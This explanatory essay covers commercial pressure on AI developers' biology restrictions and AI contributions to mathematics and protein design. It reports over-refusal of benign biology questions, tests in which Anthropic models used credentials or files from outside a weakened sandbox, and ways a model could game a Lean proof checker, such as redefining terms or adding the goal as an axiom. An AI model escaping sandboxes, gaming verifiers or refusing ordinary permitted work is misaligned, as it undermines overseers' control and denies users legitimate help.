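# Economic incentives for AI contributions to science, and what they do to restrictions on AI models

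## Research automation and the restrictions on AI models

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do tasks that paid human researchers would otherwise do, from searching the literature to designing and running experiments. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, usually called frontier models. These developers sell help with research but also limit how much of it a customer can get, above all in biology, because someone planning a biological attack could use the same help. One question is whether the money that companies and universities are ready to spend on automated research will push developers to loosen those limits. Another is how the contribution of these systems to science will develop, from the level of a human researcher to beyond it.

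On 1 July 2026 the immunologist Derya Unutmaz posted a screenshot of a conversation with Claude Fable 5, then the strongest model Anthropic had released to the general public. The model had apparently refused his request for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, a topic suitable for first-year students. Other users complained of similar trouble when they asked about mitochondria and how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*.

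Drug companies want answers of this kind, and much harder ones. Bristol Myers Squibb has worked with Anthropic on using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to assess plans for clinical studies and estimate their chances of success. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* quotes one of the company's senior vice-presidents as saying that the comparison would otherwise have taken several days. A company that pays salaries for those days has an obvious reason to pay for a model instead, and to be frustrated when a filter interferes with its use.

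### What a language model can take over

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict what comes next in a passage by training on an enormous body of text. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the text includes scientific papers, textbooks and online discussions among biologists, so a general-purpose model learns virology and genetic engineering along with other subjects. This happens even if the developer didn't set out to build a biology model. If a developer connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a computer on which it can run programs, it can carry out a series of steps as well as describe them. Such a system is usually called an agent.

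In a laboratory looking for a new antibody, a model can read the papers on the target, suggest which part of the molecule the antibody should bind, propose an experiment with its controls, write the code that analyses the measurements and draft the article. Anthropic listed much the same steps when it began to offer researchers free use of its models. In mathematics the central step is the proof, which a model can work on from start to finish without anyone having to run a laboratory experiment.

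Some of these steps are much harder to automate than others. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, trace the difficulty to four things:

- **Inputs.** Choosing a research question draws on the opinions of colleagues, news articles and funding announcements, which are scattered and not always trustworthy.
- **Computation.** The number of experiments that might test an idea grows so fast that a program cannot search them all.
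- **Hardware.** Work with the hands, such as recording from a living brain, needs advanced robotics.
- **Goals.** Some aims resist exact statement. Which of two scientific models is better can be partly a matter of taste.

The article predates today's models, and the first obstacle has probably shrunk a good deal since, because language models can read scattered prose. The hardware obstacle has shrunk less. Anthropic has a laboratory for physical experiments, but its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, still describes lab automation as "in the very early innings" in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Musslick and colleagues also give a reason for keeping people involved that would still apply if machines improved. The choice of a question depends on what a society needs, and they think humans should help decide that.

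### Why developers restrict their models

Dual-use research is work whose methods or results can be used for both good and harm. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so clear instructions for growing it would help an attacker as much as a vaccine maker. Medicines can raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a treatment for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

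A developer cannot avoid this problem by asking users what they are working on. Capable attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research, as Anthropic points out, and the model receives only the text.

In 2025, Anthropic gave two reasons for singling out biology among the many ways people can misuse a model. The first is that an infection can spread far beyond the place where an attacker releases it. The second is that the material obstacles have weakened, because DNA synthesis has become cheaper and standard laboratory kits are easy to buy. Know-how is therefore a larger share of the remaining obstacles, and a language model can supply it.

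The danger here is called uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. To measure it, Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the second group's plans much higher. But drafting a plan is far from producing a virus, and an earlier Anthropic pilot in a real laboratory, with eight participants and fairly basic tasks, found no sign of uplift. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that scientists have not agreed on how large the risk is. Developers are therefore guarding against a terrible outcome that is improbable, but they don't know how improbable, and two people who accept the same evidence could still want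 very different filters.

### The kinds of restriction

A restriction is any limit a developer places on what a model will do or who may use it. Most restrictions depend on the developer keeping the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it without the developer's filters, and train it to stop refusing requests.

Developers train some restrictions into the model itself, by rewarding it for declining certain requests or for answering them only in safe general terms. These restrictions apply to everyone who uses the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its models handle dual-use biology this way. It is hard to train a model to react to the risk in a request rather than to alarming vocabulary. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) isolates the risk by using 47 sets of three research prompts. Within each set, the framing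 of the task stays the same and only the level of biological risk changes, from benign through borderline to dual-use.

Training can also leave a skill weak, which is harder for a user to notice. In November 2026, Pietro Schirano, a software developer, complained that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use, but that during training it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills, such as work on kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. Pearl (2026) reports the exchange in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*. Whoever is right about the motive, a user has no good way to tell whether the developer limited a skill or the model never had it.

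A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that reads users' requests and the model's answers and blocks those it judges to fall in a forbidden area. The developer writes rules about what to allow, prepares examples that follow the rules and trains the classifier on them. The classifier can err by blocking a harmless request (a false positive) or letting a harmful one through (a false negative). Some false positives are deliberate, because Anthropic also blocks requests that are very likely harmless as a safety margin. When Fable 5 came out, the blocked area covered almost all of biology, apparently including Unutmaz's question. The classifier also checks files, search results and stored memory, so an attachment can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

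A blocked request may be rerouted to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the process. A blocked question about toxicology goes to an older model, Opus 5. The user sees a notice of the switch, the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes back. If the user has turned the feature off, the conversation pauses instead. Programmers who build Claude into their own software have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, a block returns a stop signal instead of an answer. The older model's reply is probably just as good for a student, but not for a drug chemist who came for the strongest model.

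A developer can also judge the person rather than the request. Under trusted access, vetted users get capabilities that are blocked for everyone else, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all run such programmes. Anthropic does this with two versions of one model, described in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In 2025 Anthropic said that it vets such users by hand, considering whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with company policy and how well it protects information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that drug companies already have protocols for handling dangerous material and that AI developers can build on them. This approach suits drug companies, but scientists without an institution have less evidence to offer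 when they are vetted.

Finally, some restrictions limit what models can do without supervision. One person familiar with Anthropic's laboratory told Reuters that the company wants Claude to direct robots through experiments with limited human intervention, while a spokesperson said that human oversight is essential for safety. For agents that work only on computers, a common limit is the sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agent away from other machines and files. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox, several of the company's models sometimes used credentials or files from outside it. Requirements for supervision matter most to the customers who have the most to gain from automation, because if a person has to approve every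 step, the customer has to pay that person.

### Three meanings of "loosening"

Suppose a filter screens 10,000 biology questions in a day, ten of them dangerous. It blocks 3,000 harmless questions and misses one dangerous one. (These numbers are invented.) Customers complain, and the developer decides to fix the problem.

The developer could accept more risk by having the filter block only questions with stronger signs of danger, in which case it might block 1,000 harmless questions and miss three dangerous ones. The developer could instead make the filter more accurate by retraining it on better examples until it blocks 1,000 harmless questions and still misses only one dangerous one. A third option is to leave the filter as it is and open the capability only to some users. If vetted scientists had asked 500 of the blocked harmless questions, 2,500 would still be blocked, and the added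 danger would depend on whether any of those scientists is dishonest or has lost a password.

People call all three "loosening", and they are hard to tell apart from outside. Accepting more risk and improving the filter both produce 2,000 fewer blocks, a figure the developer can count and will gladly publish. The developer can estimate how many dangerous requests get through by testing the filter on examples of its own, but nobody has a full count because the filter doesn't flag the real requests it misses. When Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change a loosening, while Anthropic said the filter had become better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. The fall in blocks is consistent with both descriptions.

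Commercial demand can lead developers to accept more risk, build more accurate filters, or offer trusted access. Only the first trades safety for revenue. A more accurate filter takes research time, and trusted access requires paying people to check applications. So if developers block less as demand for automated research grows, that alone will not show whether commercial incentives have made them less careful.

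### Human-level and superhuman research

Human-level research is work as good as a competent professional in the field would do, on a task of a stated kind and length. The kind and length of the task matter. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude comfortably beat world-class experts on a written test of troubleshooting in virology, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialities. It said in the same article that no language model could yet do science autonomously at an expert level. Both statements can be true, because answering a question that someone else has framed is a much smaller job than running a project for months and working out along the way which questions to ask. In August 2026 Anthropic made a stronger claim, that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, but this was still a claim about particular tasks.

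Superhuman research is research work beyond what the best human specialists achieve, and there are four ways to be beyond them.

Quality, the kind of contribution most people have in mind, means a better idea, a deeper proof, or a result that the best specialists could not have reached. Speed means getting the same result sooner. According to TechRadar, the biotechnology company Enveda used Claude to cut the time needed to check a set of manufacturing documents from more than 25 hours to under three, which is valuable even though it doesn't take exceptional insight. Breadth means competence across more fields than one person can master, and Anthropic argues that human experts already struggle to match language models on it. Volume means the amount of work done, which can be very large because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. Divergence Labs used Claude to generate about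 35,000 molecular designs for a food-allergy treatment within a month. Initial experiments identified three that bind to the target molecule and another 20 that can detach it from immune cells.

Superhuman speed, volume and quality are easy to confuse. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 completed, largely on its own, a calculation about black holes in very small universes. Physicists had known what to calculate but found it too laborious to finish. The result is good evidence of superhuman stamina, which belongs with speed and volume, but weaker evidence of superhuman quality.

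The difference affects how fast science as a whole can advance, because the research steps that AI does not speed up become bottlenecks. In drug discovery, laboratory testing is one of these steps. More designs lengthen the queue for testing, whereas better designs would shorten it because fewer would fail. Kauderer-Abrams expects the final test in biology to remain real lab work "for a while".

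## Results a computer can check: mathematics and algorithms

A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, which is probably the main reason language models have got further in mathematics than in the experimental sciences. By late November 2026 they had solved, or helped to solve, two of the most famous open problems in the field. This seems odd at first, because the models were trained to predict human writing and no human had written the solutions.

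### How a model can get past the people it learned from

In the first stage of training, the developer rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. A perfect predictor would write proofs as people do, including their mistakes. It could still do better than the average author, because people make mistakes in different places and the most likely next step is often correct. But for a problem nobody has solved, the most likely human text is a failed attempt, so a good imitator would produce one too. Imitation alone therefore tends to produce models at human level or a little above it.

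Selection removes this ceiling. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and picks among them partly at random, so a second run at the same problem can take a different path. Suppose one run in a hundred reaches a correct proof. A verifier, which is whatever checks that a proposed result is right, rejects the other ninety-nine. The developer can keep the proof and stop there, or go on to reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. After that, perhaps five runs in a hundred succeed. The model also occasionally solves some problems it practically could not solve before, and the developer can train on those in turn.

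This training works even when nobody knows the answer in advance, so the skill of the people who wrote the training text no longer limits what the model can learn. The limits are now whether the model occasionally happens to solve a problem, since the developer has nothing to reinforce if it never does, and whether the verifier is correct.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without human games, and beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a computer could check the result of every game without error. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used selection to improve algorithms. A language model proposed changes to a program, an automatic test scored each version, and the next round started from the best versions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with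 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

The usual verifier for proofs is Lean, a programming language for writing both a statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. With a perfect verifier, 300 attempts therefore have about a 95% chance of producing at least one verified success. If training raises the chance per attempt to 5%, 59 attempts give the same 95% chance.

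The verifier's accuracy matters just as much. If 100 of 10,000 attempts are right, a verifier that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones will accept 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so only about half of what it accepts is right. On a harder problem, with 10 right answers in 10,000, it would accept 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones. Making more attempts doesn't help, because the accepted wrong answers increase in proportion to the right ones. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because it rewards any answer that gets past the verifier, including those that do so by a trick.

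Lean's kernel very rarely accepts a proof wrongly, but only if the model cannot tamper with its input. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe how they guarded against this when they tested models on open problems. A model could, for example, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or add the statement it is supposed to prove as an axiom. Their checker therefore compares the statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and reruns the whole proof through the kernel from scratch.

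### A false start, then real results

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems, from the many hundreds posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had searched the literature and found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website of Erdős problems, didn't know about, which is still useful work.

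The next attempts used better checks. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues had a Google DeepMind agent write its proofs directly in Lean. It resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements, though Adamczewski and Bloom counted these as only four unambiguously settled problems. Another project, First Proof, used problems that mathematicians had encountered in their own research and solved without publishing the answers. In its second round, thirty expert referees graded the work of four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This is fairly direct evidence that AI can do human-level research on problems with short proofs.

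On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebraic geometry and said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered it. On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results from its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions, while the model generated the mathematical arguments.

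OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems. Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not report how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom summarise, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, objected more generally that companies announce AI successes but not failures, leave out the cost, don't disclose how much people helped, and often leave it unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

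### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built a test to meet most of these objections. Bloom chose 68 of the open Erdős problems that he considered most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, but no human help or internet access. A problem counted as solved only if the model proved or disproved it in Lean.

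Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models tested, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Epoch AI then let Astra try again, less systematically and often with more money. Over all attempts it solved five problems:

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
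|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest open Erdős problem. Erdős posed it in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The first *n* powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and the largest of them is 2 to the power *n* − 1. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power *n*. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

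The prices in the table are misleading alone because they leave out failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution in the main test at roughly $10,000, since about one attempt in 33 succeeded. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved problems, which may still be cheap for a result worth a good journal article.

The failures also show that the chance of success per attempt varied between problems. Astra made 172 complete attempts on 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. Including the attempts in the table, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had had a 7% chance, the successes would have been spread over about a dozen problems, but they fell on only five. Repeated attempts help on problems just within a model's ability, such as 548 and 571, but at these budgets they produced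 no solutions for most of the list.

The test may understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean is a separate and sometimes enormous job. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on.

A stronger model seems to have helped more than extra attempts did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

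### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In that release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, and grouped them into 372 families of results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it judged significant. That is about one family for every eleven problems. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard for computers to solve even approximately.

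Each result took little effort. OpenAI compared the average to three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, a spokesperson said nearly every result came from one agent given one prompt, though some took several tries.

About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depend on weaker checks, and no outsider knows how many wrong proofs those checks accept. Suppose, for illustration, that the model had produced a flawed proof for each of the roughly 3,600 remaining problems and that OpenAI's checks had missed 1% of them. About 36 of the 372 families would then be wrong, nearly all among those without a Lean proof.

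OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

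Many of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was less critical of the ones he looked at, which he thought cited other authors better.

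Seven weeks later, some of the larger claims were still unresolved. The release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article.

OpenAI added three more claims on 26 October. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem faster than a given limit. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that faster programs were impossible, though disproving it doesn't by itself produce one. Another claim extends the Kakeya conjecture, about turning an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible, from three dimensions to any number. OpenAI published the model's output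 for both. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof that the equations of Yang–Mills theory in particle physics have a sound mathematical basis, while a committee of five physicists considers it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians resent this secrecy. Until outsiders can read the proof, there is little reason to count it.

Results about algorithms can be dual-use, unlike most pure mathematics. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 searching for cryptographic weaknesses with its model Mythos Preview, and found some. An attack on a cipher is also easy to verify, because one can run it and see whether it recovers the message.

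### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. One is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had found a flow that blows up.

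About 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours and produced some 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean. If the proof held up, it would be the most important by an AI model up to then, by a significant margin, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

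Clay accepts an answer to any of four versions of the Navier-Stokes problem. OpenAI's answer covers only the two that allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, as Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains. Whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force remains open.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. One estimate in OpenAI's paper is stronger than the corresponding estimate in the code, so the code cannot guarantee that the written argument is correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but a mathematician who reads OpenAI's paper to learn why it is true may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

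Credit for the result is also disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related equations. They alleged that OpenAI accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations. If the figure is roughly right, this result cost hundreds of times as much as solving a typical Erdős problem. It is also uncertain how much human insight went into it.

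### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, another of Clay's seven problems, dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, and is off by only 38,262. The hypothesis would guarantee that the error stays small however far one counts. The zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, control this error, and the hypothesis states that all of them, apart from a well-understood family, have real part one half.

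According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proportion of zeros for which mathematicians can prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's October release included a claim that no zero has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis, along with a broader version on which many other theorems depend. If he is right, OpenAI's claim about 7/8 is also true, whether or not OpenAI's proof holds.

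He published 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable proof. Claude had generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable.

The checking took about a day. The volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. It also reports that two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and that several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Sutherland ran his own checks and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解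 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof could be wrong only if all these programs failed on the same point, which is very unlikely.

Clay still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Acceptance could take a while, because Alpöge himself says he doesn't yet understand all the mathematics in the proof.

It is harder to say how much of the achievement is Claude's, because the account of who did what depends on Alpöge's word, while the correctness of the proof doesn't. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since his student days, and he steered the work towards a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a long chain of transformations,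 and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He hasn't disclosed his prompts or the amount of computing, and he works for a company that had started trading on the stock market the day before.

Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. That is fair, though nearly every proof by a human also builds on such structures. Judged by quality, Alpöge and Claude together went beyond what the best specialists had achieved, since the proof had eluded them for 167 years. The Erdős problems are better evidence of what models can do alone, because Epoch AI allowed no human guidance.

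### Who chose the questions?

A common objection is that solving a problem is only part of mathematics, and perhaps the easier part. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what the key intermediate results should be than to prove them. In the best-documented cases, people chose the questions. Erdős posed or popularised the 68 problems and Bloom selected them, the Clay Mathematics Institute put Navier–Stokes on its list, and Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was young.

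The choice of question can matter a great deal even when the model does all the proving. Zvi argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only barrier to a result is that nobody has asked a model the right question. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, users found that two models already on the market could prove one of them in an ordinary chat.

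October's release may be the exception. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because those questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, so it remains a guess. If they are right, models can already produce questions in bulk, though not necessarily good ones.

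Mathematicians disagree about how much the work as a whole is worth. Bloom calls the solutions to three earlier Erdős problems, including the one on unit distances, a watershed. Michael Douglas of Harvard said that a new era for mathematics began on the day of the October release, which he ranked above the Navier–Stokes result. But in September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had signed a statement that companies harm the field when they use its problems as benchmarks. Caraiani says that mathematics exists to explain why things are true, and worries that a proof nobody understands doesn't do that yet.

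Generating many candidates and keeping those that pass a check does not easily help a model choose better questions or write better explanations, because no program can tell whether a question is worth asking or an explanation is illuminating. A developer could train a model to predict which questions mathematicians will find important, but the model would then be imitating mathematicians and would again be limited by their judgment, whereas selecting results with an automatic check avoids that limit.

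## Results that need experiments: biology and chemistry

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. If a language model proposes a protein that should attach to a tumour cell, somebody has to make the protein and test whether it attaches. That costs money and takes days, and the measurement can be wrong. Generating many candidates and keeping the ones that pass a test still works, but progress depends on how many tests somebody will pay for.

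### The price of a hit

Suppose a laboratory charges $500 to test one molecule. If 1% of a model's designs work, finding one that works takes 100 tests on average and costs $50,000. If 10% work, it costs $5,000. A developer can often make up for a mediocre model in mathematics by running it more times, but in biology and chemistry the extra laboratory tests quickly become expensive, so a better model is worth more.

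Noise raises the price of a hit further. Suppose the test misses one hit in ten and wrongly passes 2% of the duds. It then passes nine hits and about 20 duds from a batch of 1,000 designs with ten real hits. Retesting all 29 costs only another $14,500 and removes nearly all the duds, but it will probably lose one real hit too. A confirmed hit then costs about $64,000. Because of noise, the best result among thousands is also usually partly luck, and it tends to look worse when somebody repeats the experiment.

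Experiments also take time. If one takes a week, a model gets about 50 rounds of feedback a year, though each round can include thousands of designs.

The usual workaround is to have a computer program predict which designs will work, which is cheaper than testing them all, and send only the best-scoring ones to the laboratory. The predictions are often wrong, but they don't have to be very accurate to save more money than they cost. In the example above, a program that raised the hit rate from 1% to 10% would save $45,000 per hit.

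### Proteins that stick to a target

Anthropic tried this with binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule. Many modern medicines work by binding to a molecule in the body, so finding a binder is a common early step in making a drug. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, designed binders for 16 targets (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*).

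People chose the targets, opened a cloud computing account and restarted sessions that crashed. Claude did the rest of the design work. It read up on each target, chose which part of its surface to aim at, installed open-source programs for designing proteins, and scored the candidates with other programs that predict how two molecules fit together. After 24 to 48 hours, it delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two contract laboratories, one Swiss and one Californian, then made the proteins and measured binding. Neither laboratory knew which model had produced a design or how highly the model had ranked it.

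One target clumped together during the tests, so its measurements were unusable. For the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, as did 49% of Claude's first choices. Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Every design failed for the remaining target, a protein called MBP. A known binder worked on the same equipment, so the problem was probably the designs rather than the test.

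Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares the 27% hit rate with a typical 10% to 15%. This comparison is weak because some targets are far easier than others. *Latent-X* (2025), which introduces a specialised design model, reports hit rates above 90% on its own test targets for one class of small ring-shaped molecules.

Open protein design competitions run by Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss laboratory, give a better comparison. Adaptyv says Claude's hit rates were higher than in any of them. In the contest for a human protein called RBX1, 9 of the entrants' 245 from-scratch designs bound to it, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. When the laboratory remade the winning entry and measured it on the same plate as Claude's best design, Claude's bound more than ten times as tightly. But Claude's reading list included reports and results from Adaptyv's competitions.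 If they covered the RBX1 contest, Claude could learn from the competitors' failures, an advantage the competitors didn't have.

It is also hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Specialised programs generated the shapes and nearly all the sequences, and Claude worked from a prompt of about 16,000 words that set out what an expert knows about running such a project. About two thirds of it concerned management, such as how to pace the budget and supervise other copies of the model. Shanehsazzadeh doesn't compare Claude with a human specialist who had the same programs, budget and instructions. The experiment is good evidence that a model can do the specialist's job of choosing and coordinating tools at superhuman speed, taking a day or two instead of the weeks or months that Anthropic says are normal. It is much weaker evidence that the quality of the model's work is superhuman.

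The budgets give a rough estimate of the cost per binder. A 48-hour run on 14 targets had up to $50,000 for rented computers, or about $120 per design. A 24-hour run on a single target had up to $10,000, or about $330 per design. Mythos Preview's hit rate was 26.7% in the 14-target run and 35.1% in the single-target runs. Adding the invented figure of $500 per test, and leaving out the cost of Claude, a binder costs about $2,300 in the 14-target run and $2,400 in the single-target runs. So the extra computing per design raised the hit rate but didn't make binders cheaper. It would pay off if each test cost thousands of dollars, as animal tests easily can.

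Newer models may do better. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that 6 of the 12 molecules that Mythos 5.1 designed were hits. With so few molecules, though, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

### Thirty thousand recipes for one protein

Some experiments are cheap enough to run in bulk. Laboratories usually make a protein by putting DNA into living cells and letting them grow. In cell-free protein synthesis, they instead mix the DNA with an extract of broken-open bacteria and a couple of dozen chemicals. The chemicals affect one another, so it's hard to work out the best recipe by reasoning alone.

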